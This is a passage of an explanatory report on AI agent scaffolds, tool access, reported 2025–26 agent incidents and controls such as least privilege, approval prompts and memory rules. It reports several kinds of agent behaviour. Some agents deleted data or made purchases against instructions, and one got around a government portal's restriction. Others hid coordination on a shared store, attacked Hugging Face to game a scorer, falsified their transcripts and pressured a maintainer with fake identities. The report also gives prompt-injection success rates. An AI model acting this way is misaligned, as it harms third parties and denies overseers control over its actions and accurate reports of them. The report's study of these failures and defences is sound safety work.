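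Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems but only between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by no more than 0.10 on any benchmark. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the estimated reliability of an overall model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

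Hardy and colleagues also found about even odds that models or scaffolds cause the larger overall differences in success. But they found an 84 percent probability that changing the scaffold alters success on particular tasks more than changing the model does. Two scaffolds with the same average success rate can therefore solve different tasks, and an evaluator would see this only by counting the tasks gained and lost when switching between them.

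These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. On the website tasks, the researchers' measure of how closely model rankings agree between two scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95 percent interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score depends on whether the agent finishes each level and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives the results for two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

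| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
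| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The widely reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent are the best from each harness, reached at different effort levels. When both harnesses run at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. The gap is larger at every other effort level, and the higher-scoring harness costs less at every level.

The harnesses differ in what the model can carry from one turn to the next. In the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning between calls, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations.

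OpenAI had identified the same problem two months earlier. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

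Neither test shows how much each feature contributed, because the published scores come from runs with both on or both off. But with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7 percent using the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above Astra's best result in the Standard harness. If the model writes little or no private reasoning at that setting, preserving it can't explain the difference, so compaction or some other feature of the adapter must have a large effect.

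ARC Prize concluded that the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize will publish both results, and it does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. OpenAI recommends testing with its own settings because they match how people use its products. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher score when it claims that the model has reached the top of the benchmark.

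The appropriate figure depends on the claim. A developer choosing a product should look at the adapter score, since customers will have the adapter's features. But many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent on the Standard harness. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent.

It is less clear whether the adapter made Astra more reliable or more capable. The adapter let the model keep what it had already worked out. It did not supply missing facts, as an order database does, because the Standard harness already provides everything needed to solve each game. In that respect it resembles code in Koplow and colleagues' puzzle, which prevented slips in a procedure the model already knew.

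The change can extend what an agent achieves in a single attempt. In one public game, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's settings, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had finished more than the first. But the scores don't distinguish greater range from greater reliability. A low score may mean that the agent failed a level or that it took many more actions than a person would. ARC Prize also published only one score per setting, not a success rate over repeated attempts. Playing every game 20 times in each harness would show whether Astra never finishes certain levels without the adapter or just finishes them less often.

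### When more tools get in the way

A scaffold can also lower a model's performance by offering it too many tools. Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Tools*, gave three models libraries of 100, 250 or 500 small Python functions, such as unit converters and gas-law formulas, to help with questions in chemistry, mathematics, physics and materials science. A search program selected the functions whose descriptions best matched either the whole question or each step a model had divided it into.

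Three models, four subjects and two search methods give 24 comparisons between the smallest and largest libraries. Accuracy was lower with the largest library in 18 of them and higher in six, with an average drop of about two points. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest drop, from 35.8 to 24.0 percent on materials science, which is below the 30.1 percent it scored with no tools. GPT-3.5-turbo had the largest rise, five points on mathematics.

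Lu and colleagues attribute the losses to near-duplicates. A larger library contains more functions that resemble the right one but make slightly different assumptions, and these can push the right one out of the search results. If it appears, the model still has to tell it apart from the others. The search returns only three functions per step in the researchers' main setup, so a bigger library makes the search harder without putting more tools in the context window.

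Dividing the question into steps usually raised accuracy but did not prevent the losses. These occurred in nine of 12 comparisons with either search method. Most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, and all three models are old. A current model might choose better among similar functions, but it would still depend on the search to find the right one.

Even a library of 500 functions usually helped. Accuracy was higher with it than with no functions in 23 of the 24 comparisons. These comparisons probably overstate the library's benefit, because the researchers had kept only functions that helped produce correct answers to the questions they used to build it.

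### Do agents now improve mainly through outside structure?

Some people think agents have improved recently mainly because developers move work out of the model and into memory stores, tools and control software. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the improvement in real-world use came from Claude Code and Codex rather than better models, and that METR missed it by not testing models in those products. A reply on METR's behalf points out that METR had tested both products.

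The opposing view is that better models make scaffolds matter less. A weak model may need instructions to plan, check its work and try again, which a strong one does without prompting. METR's results support this view, since with Opus 4.5 a simple loop did as well as a heavily engineered product.

On ARC-AGI-3, both the model and the scaffold had a large effect on scores. In the Standard harness, the score rose by 55 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Changing the scaffold added about 36 points for Astra at maximum effort, compared with 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, so the stronger model did not depend less on its scaffold.

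Other evidence on recent models is weaker but also shows large effects. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16 percent. The company is promoting its product, and the two tests may have differed in other ways. On a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, Astra built 15.8 percent of 101 financial models correctly in Codex and 7.9 percent in ChatGPT, a difference of only eight tasks.

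The CORE-Bench results also count against both views. The newest of the four models gained the most from Claude Code, the opposite of what the second view predicts. But the same scaffold made Opus 4.1 perform worse, so it was not an improvement in itself.

Scaffolds both give a model instructions and control its access to information, and distinguishing these two jobs would explain most of these results. A strong model may no longer need instructions on how to plan, but it still can't use information that the scaffold has discarded or never provided. Claude Code's to-do lists and planning calls would then add little to METR's simple loop, while discarding Astra's earlier reasoning would greatly reduce its performance. None of these studies tested this explanation directly. To test it, an evaluator would have to vary instructions and access to information separately, across several generations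 of models.

It is also becoming harder to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. If a company trains a model to work with its own scaffold, the improvement is in the model's weights but appears only when the two are used together. The CORE-Bench team expects this to give companies that build models an advantage over outside developers. The team had planned its leaderboard assuming that one scaffold could serve many models, but now doubts that this still holds.

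### Why a weak scaffold can make a model look safe

Safety evaluators often want to know the most a model could do in the hands of a skilled user. Testing it in a weak scaffold gives them only a lower bound. Suppose a rule required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 percent on a test of a dangerous skill. With a gap like Astra's, a model could score 63 percent in the evaluator's scaffold, fall below the threshold, and then perform at 99 percent in the product customers receive.

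The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the term "elicitation" for trying to bring out a model's full ability with methods such as better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and agent scaffolds. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. AISI asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures, keep test answers from leaking into the scaffold, and report both the methods that worked and those that did not.

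An agent's measured performance depends on its computing budget as well as its scaffold's design. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising this budget changes both measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, success rates rose by up to 25 percent across the study's seven benchmarks, with notable gains in cybersecurity and software. Newer models benefited more from larger budgets, so a fixed budget understates their ability more than that of older models.

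A test result can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. AISI lists new tools and new agent frameworks among the reasons to test a model again after its release.

A weak scaffold can hide harmful behaviour as well as ability. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that used the wrong credit card to book a flight. An agent whose browser crashes before it reaches the payment page can't make that mistake in a test, but it may once somebody fixes the browser.

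## What new actions and harms come with access to tools?

An agent can only do the harm that its tools and permissions allow. Suppose a model misplaces a decimal point and concludes that a refund should be $2,074 instead of $20.74. An agent that can only read the shop's records reports the wrong figure, while an agent with access to the payment service pays it. Access to outside resources widens the range of actions an agent can take, and the range of harm it can do, without any change to the model's weights.

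### Which access improves accuracy and which only allows action

| Access | How it can improve accuracy | What else it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Live information | Supplies current facts | Sending requests to other people's computers |
| Running code | Calculates exactly, tests a proposal | Changing files, installing software, calling other services |
| Credentials, such as passwords and keys | Open private records that the task requires | Anything else the account is allowed to do |
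| Memory across sessions | Supplies facts and lessons from earlier work | Carrying a mistake or an old permission into a new task |
| Stores shared between agents | Supply files and findings from other agents | Joint work that nobody planned |
| Write permission on outside systems | Usually adds nothing | Payments, deletions, purchases, messages |

Only the last kind of access is purely for acting. Permission to pay a refund, for example, doesn't help an agent calculate the refund amount more accurately. Trial and error is a partial exception, because a coding agent learns something by changing a file and running the result, though it can usually learn the same thing from a disposable copy.

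The other kinds of access are harder to restrict because they serve both purposes. A login that lets an agent read an order may also let it delete one. A developer can sometimes allow reading without deleting, for example with a read-only account. Web access is harder to divide this way because even a search for facts sends requests to other people's computers.

### How fewer errors can cost more

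An agent with more access may make fewer mistakes and still do more damage. In a hypothetical example, a read-only agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 5 percent wrong, at $10 per error, for a total of $500. A second agent, with better tools and permission to write, gets only 2 percent of the same number of decisions wrong. Most of its errors also cost $10, but one in 100 costs $100,000, so its expected total is about $20,200.

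If *N* is the number of decisions, *e* the error rate, *s* the share of errors that are serious, *c* the cost of an ordinary error and *C* the cost of a serious one, then

expected cost = *N* × *e* × ((1 − *s*) × *c* + *s* × *C*)

The expected cost of the second agent's errors is 20 × (0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $100,000), or about $20,200. It makes 60 percent fewer errors than the first agent, but their total expected cost is 40 times as high.

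A short trial would probably miss this. The chance of a serious error is 1 in 5,000 per decision, so about 82 percent of trials with 1,000 decisions would have no serious errors. In those trials, the second agent's errors would cost around $200, and that agent would look like the better choice.

Reducing the expected cost to $500 through accuracy alone would mean cutting the error rate from 2 percent to about 0.05 percent. Limiting the damage is easier. A rule that kept any single error from costing more than $1,000 would reduce the expected cost to about $400 with no change in accuracy. The calculation also leaves out the value of the work. If the second agent saves the shop more than about $20 each time it acts on a decision, it is worth having even without a limit, provided the shop can survive a loss of $100,000.

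Engineers in safety-critical fields assess how likely a failure is separately from how much harm it would do. A component that seldom fails but causes serious harm when it does may be less acceptable than one that fails often but harmlessly. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

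Rabanser and colleagues describe two incidents from 2025 involving products in ordinary use. In July, the software company Replit's coding assistant, which had access to change a live database, deleted all of it despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A few months earlier, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler had asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator could place orders as well as search, and it spent $31.43 on the delivery service Instacart without his approval, although OpenAI had designed it to ask for confirmation before any purchase.

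The losses were very different, but in both cases the agent was technically able to do something it was not supposed to do. Withholding a permission stops an action even if the model proposes it, while an instruction in the context window only affects what the model is likely to propose. By contrast, a business chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 repeatedly gave illegal advice but could only answer questions, so somebody had to follow the advice before it did any harm.

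In the two best-documented incidents of 2026, the agents belonged to OpenAI and were not serving customers. On 18 June, an agent with web access was researching public spending on medicines in Australia. A government site for health insurance statistics denied it certain information, and the agent got around the restriction, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent opened public and non-public files and, although its task required only reading, also wrote files to another organisation's internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*.

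OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and informed the government on 10 September. The government's systems had not detected the breach, and the official investigation will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

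### Agents with a shared store

The other incident, in July 2026, was a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It began during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security weaknesses. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents could run commands and code on computers and had access to an internal store of software packages. They were not supposed to have open internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

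The package store mattered most because many agents used it, all with the same credentials. In May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store, which OpenAI had set up only to supply software, became a message board.

After agents gained control of the store, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July and tightened access over the next day. Agents built a new board on 8 July. One of the two models involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It had been in training while the first board existed and may have learned to look for such a channel. If so, clearing the store could not remove that behavior.

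Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of the second board in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

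Most of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake. They wanted to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined it because they expected the results to help the group.

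The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They also obtained some of the company's internal credentials and data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with public models or datasets. When the company published the disclosure on 16 July, it was still assessing whether they had reached customer or partner data. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials.

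The shared board made the agents more capable as a group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but gave the others information. An evaluator who scored each agent separately would count these runs as failures and miss what the group learned from them.

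The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained false entries, though all the changes they saw were small. Memory systems and human reviewers both treat a transcript as an accurate record of what happened, which is safe only if the agent can't alter it.

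### The UK tests with live internet access

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes actions that some of the institute's agents took against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks on which agents had to solve a security challenge. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they did not break out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

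Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

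Some of these runs were connected. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and it also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. The agents were using the internet as shared storage, as agents at OpenAI had used the package store.

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own test. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it seem that the agent could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid contact with real people, because it had not expected models with safety training to need that instruction.

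### Why incidents don't give a rate

The reports on Replit, Operator and the Medicare portal can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they don't count all the occasions on which something could have gone wrong. One deletion in 1,000 database sessions would be a rate 100,000 times higher than one in 100 million.

The number of known incidents also depends on whether companies look for them and disclose them. OpenAI took about two months to discover the Medicare breach. Fortune (2026) reports that another large group of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The number of reports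 has therefore risen partly because companies began to search their records, and failures that did no visible harm are the least likely to become known.

AISI's rate was 10 runs in 122, or 8 percent, on one difficult challenge with the filters off and no live monitoring designed for the test. The runs influenced one another, so they don't count as 122 independent trials. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face also influenced one another. Over 90 percent of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in, so the incident looks more like one failure that spread than like 700 independent failures.

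Case reports don't establish causes either, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks with less access. An agent without a connection to Hugging Face could not have attacked it, but it is much less clear whether removing only the message board, or only the impossible tasks, would have prevented the attack. OpenAI says the protections in its public products would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe, but the incident did not test them.

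### Unsafe behaviour carried by memory

Researchers have run controlled comparisons for one kind of access, memory across sessions. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether agents act less safely after storing experience from harmless tasks. The agents completed ordinary web and household tasks and saved short descriptions of how they had done them. They then received harmful requests, which they should have refused, with up to three of these descriptions in the context window. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the agents acted unsafely, in percent.

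| Model | BrowserART (web), before | BrowserART, after | Agent-SafetyBench (web), before | Agent-SafetyBench, after | SafeAgentBench (household), before | SafeAgentBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 50.0 | 56.9 | 63.6 | 21.2 | 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 34.6 | 37.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 | 61.0 | 39.7 | 42.5 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 51.1 | 25.3 | 28.6 |
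| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 | 76.0 | 51.8 | 54.2 | 20.1 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 | 73.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 20.4 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 77.0 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 15.6 | 21.2 |

All 21 comparisons showed an increase, averaging about 12 points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on the household tasks.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether the longer input was responsible by replacing the stored experience with extra description of the same length in the instructions. They tested five of the models with a memory that the agent updates as it works. On BrowserART, the average rate of unsafe behaviour was 41 percent without memory, 53 percent with it and 43 percent with the extra description. On the household tasks, the corresponding rates were 23, 30 and 23 percent. The increase therefore came from the content of the experience.

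Retrieving more stored experience from harmless tasks made agents less safe, even though each item was harmless. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that such tasks never require a refusal, so the stored experience describes how to continue and finish a task but never when to stop.

Part of the increase came from greater capability. Depending on the model, the researchers attributed 18 to 39 percent of the household cases that changed from safe to unsafe mainly to formatting. Without memory, the agent had failed to format its output so that the simulated house could carry it out. Memory corrected the format, so the agent could then do what the harmful request asked. These agents had seemed safe partly because they were incompetent, much as a weak scaffold can hide what a model can do.

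Storing examples of refusals made the agents safer, but they also refused harmless requests more often and completed fewer ordinary tasks. Checking each action before the agent takes it may involve less of a trade-off. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar loss of safety in five models that reused skills from harmless tasks, including skills written by experts. Checking each proposed action against the current request reduced violations, and the agents kept the skills' benefit for ordinary work.

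An agent with memory can also keep applying a permission that was meant for one occasion. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to skip confirmation during a routine clean-up, and the agent later skipped it on tasks where a mistake would be serious. Similarly, if a manager once told a refund agent not to ask for approval while processing test orders, it could later issue real refunds without approval. The researchers designed these scenarios to bring out harmful effects and mostly tested one family of models, so the results show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

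Measuring the effect over a long period requires a comparison with an agent that has no memory. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that risk rose over a series of tasks in agents with and without memory, because the tasks changed. Zhao and colleagues' main comparison avoids this problem by using the same harmful requests before and after. Somebody can also tamper with an agent's memory. In a test reported in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (Sakib and Das, 2026), planted false notes changed 82 of 1,064 answers to multiple-choice questions.

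### What agents achieve when they can act

The benefits of letting agents act are easier to measure than the harms, because benchmarks count completed tasks. Even without memory, the agent that Lee and colleagues tested completed 87 percent of requests in a simulated shop and about three-quarters of jobs in simulated apps, and the six coding models in Chen and colleagues' study fixed between 60 and 74 percent of the bugs they were given. A read-only agent might have described many of these changes correctly, but a person would have had to make them.

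These figures don't measure the harm that failures cause. The shop agent failed about one request in eight, and refunding the wrong customer counts the same in its score as leaving an order untouched. Nobody loses money in a simulated shop, so a high success rate there doesn't show whether the agent would be worth the risk in a real one.

There is less evidence from real work, but the breach of Hugging Face is one example. The company detected the attack partly with a language model that sorts security alerts. It then had agents analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attackers had done and which credentials they had touched. Hugging Face says that this took hours instead of the usual days, although it did not do the same analysis by hand for comparison. Most of this work required only permission to read the logs.

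Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for this work, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

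## How is an agent's access to outside resources governed?

The company that deploys an agent decides which accounts, tools and networks the agent can reach. Companies that build models can restrict access further, and governments have begun to issue rules and guidance. The most direct limits are technical. Software outside the model blocks any action the agent isn't permitted to take, so these limits work even when the model's judgement fails.

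### Technical limits and their costs

| Control | In the refund agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (only the access a task needs) | It can open the current customer's order but nobody else's | Somebody has to predict what each task needs |
| Separate read and write permissions | One login reads orders, another pays refunds | More accounts to set up and maintain |
| Short-lived credentials | Permission to pay lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment | Every refund needs a new permission |
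| Sandbox (an isolated place to run code) | Its calculations run on a machine with no network connection | Each new tool needs configuring |
| Spending caps | It can pay up to $50 per refund and $1,000 per day | Valid refunds wait once it reaches a limit |
| Human approval | A manager approves any refund above $50 | Delay, and the manager's attention |
| Logs | Every call and result goes into a record the agent can't edit | Another copy of customers' data to protect |

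The refund agent needs both spending caps. With only the $50 limit per refund, an agent stuck in a loop could still pay out $5,000 in 100 refunds.

Models do poorly when a developer instead tells them to use no more access than they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, a 2026 study of eleven models, found that most sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have sufficed, and that they did this much more often after a tool had failed. Models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that the agent will read. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) left four models to manage their own privileges and attacked each one 500 times in each of two agent designs. On average, 91 percent of attacks succeeded in one design and 79 percent in the other.

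Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A phone app's developer knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs. An agent usually has the same tools for every task, and the only person who could restrict them may be a user with no training in security, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out.

Many deployers also give agents more access than necessary. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST, describes people handing agents their own passwords, or long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them. If the refund agent uses the manager's login, the shop can't tell from its records which of them approved a payment. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to the person or system it works for, and credentials that grant limited access and expire quickly.

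### Permission for one call at a time

In *AgentCap*, Suresh and Gao (2026) built and tested a system that combines several of these limits. Suppose the shop adapted their example bank policy to its refunds. When the model proposes a refund, a separate program checks that the policy allows the stated purpose, that the agent already has permission to read the order, and that the card number doesn't come only from untrusted text, such as an email. If every check passes, the program issues a signed permission that allows one payment within the next 30 seconds. A gateway verifies the permission and passes the call to the payment service.

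The researchers tested AgentCap on two collections of tasks with prompt injection attacks. The table gives percentages, except in the last column.

| Task set and model | Attacks that succeeded, without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Change in success on tasks without attacks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6 | 5.1 | −3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2 | 0.0 | −7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2 | 8.6 | −11.7 |
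| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0 | 0.0 | −5.9 |

The losses in the last column range from three to seven tasks, and each result comes from a single run, so the loss of usefulness is uncertain. It could be larger in practice, because Suresh and Gao wrote their policies after seeing descriptions of the test's tasks, and a shop can't see its future requests. Having a model write the policy is easier but may block more legitimate work. With GPT-4o, a system that uses model-written policies completed 68 percent of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78 percent for AgentCap.

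Hand-written policies contain mistakes too. The researchers' checking program found that two contradictory rules in a customer service policy prevented any agent from ever using a tool for deleting customers. Refused requests also lower an agent's trust score, and under the default settings, three in a row shut it out completely. An agent that repeatedly filled in a request wrongly would lose access just as an agent under attack would.

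AgentCap is mainly designed to stop attackers, and it wouldn't necessarily catch an honest error. The example policy for payments checks where the recipient came from but not where the amount came from, so it would allow a $2,074 refund to the right customer. The refund agent's policy checker would refuse that payment because it exceeds what the customer paid, as long as the scaffold runs the checker on every payment.

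Stricter controls on how information moves between tools can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *APPA* (2026) reports that under such controls, none of 720 attempted attacks succeeded and agents completed 64 to 77 percent of their tasks. With the controls open, agents completed 90 to 92.5 percent, but 30 to 39.5 percent of attacks succeeded. Much of the agents' success under the controls came from telling them how to proceed after a refusal. When the researchers removed this guidance in a second set of tasks, one agent's success rate fell to 35 percent.

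### When a person has to approve

Human approval is supposed to catch what fixed rules miss, but people stop reading the approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Better evidence comes from a test with 1,053 paid participants, in which the company replaced a routine request with a dangerous command partway through a session. Only 13.6 percent of participants caught it. Among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts, about 5 percent did.

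Some users turn the prompts off altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. (Some reports involved both problems.)

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

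The researchers showed such requests to 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four kinds of prompt. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The call, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
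| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the combined effect is uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

Unsafe requests rarely make up half of real requests, so blocking legitimate ones by mistake matters more in practice. If one request in 100 were unsafe and the same rates applied, replacing the short description with the fullest prompt would stop about 31 more unsafe actions in every 10,000 requests but also block about 580 more legitimate ones. That may be worthwhile for large payments but not for $5 refunds.

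Agents can preserve people's attention by asking for approval less often. Several coding agents interrupt the user only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a method that tied each approval to the exact effect of an action and averaged 0.75 prompts per task. Agents completed all 97 ordinary tasks, but the approvers were simulated and so could not tire as people do.

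*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action can be undone and reserving stronger warnings for actions that can't. A deployer can also make more actions reversible. If the shop held each refund for an hour before paying it, staff could cancel a mistaken one, though customers would wait longer.

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. In the same test, auto mode caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands. However, Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that in an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, it missed 17 percent of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes. Those customers chose to adopt it, so other differences between them and the rest may explain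 part of the increase.

### Controls on memory

A stored item can affect an agent long after the task that produced it, so memory needs its own controls. The refund agent might store a lesson about tax, a customer's address and a manager's instruction to skip approval for test orders, and each needs to be handled differently.

Provenance is a record of where an item came from. For the tax lesson, it would include the original refund, its outcome, and whether a person or a model wrote the lesson. Linking items to their sources made Lee and colleagues' agents more reliable, with modest overhead. Provenance also matters for security, since an instruction planted in an email may look like the shop's own policy once a model has summarised the email. AgentCap doesn't yet track sources through long-term memory, which Suresh and Gao leave for future work.

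Retention rules set how long the agent's memory keeps each item. The shop could keep the tax lesson until its refund policy changes and delete the address when the order can no longer be returned. The manager's instruction should not be in memory. If the scaffold looks up permissions in the policy each time, an old exception can't affect real refunds.

Correcting or deleting an item also means finding its copies in summaries, the search index, the conversation history and the records of later refunds. Deletion need not make an agent less useful, as Xiong and colleagues found when they removed poor and rarely used records.

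When the stored items describe people, some of these controls are legal duties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for a stated purpose, keep it accurate, and store only what they need for that purpose, for only as long as they need it. People can ask to see their data, have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, have it deleted. A company may still have to keep some records, such as invoices for tax purposes.

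A note about a named customer is personal data wherever the shop stores it, even though the regulation wasn't written with agents in mind. Protecting that data can conflict with recording provenance, because the source that supports the tax lesson also contains the customer's name, address and purchases. The shop could keep only the prices, the tax and the outcome, which are enough to check the lesson. It would then have to make sure nobody could trace those figures back to her.

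### What connection standards leave open

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines a common format for each tool's name, purpose, arguments and labels, so an agent can use a new payment service without custom code. It also covers how an application logs in to the server that provides the tools, using OAuth, an established method for granting access to an account without sharing the password.

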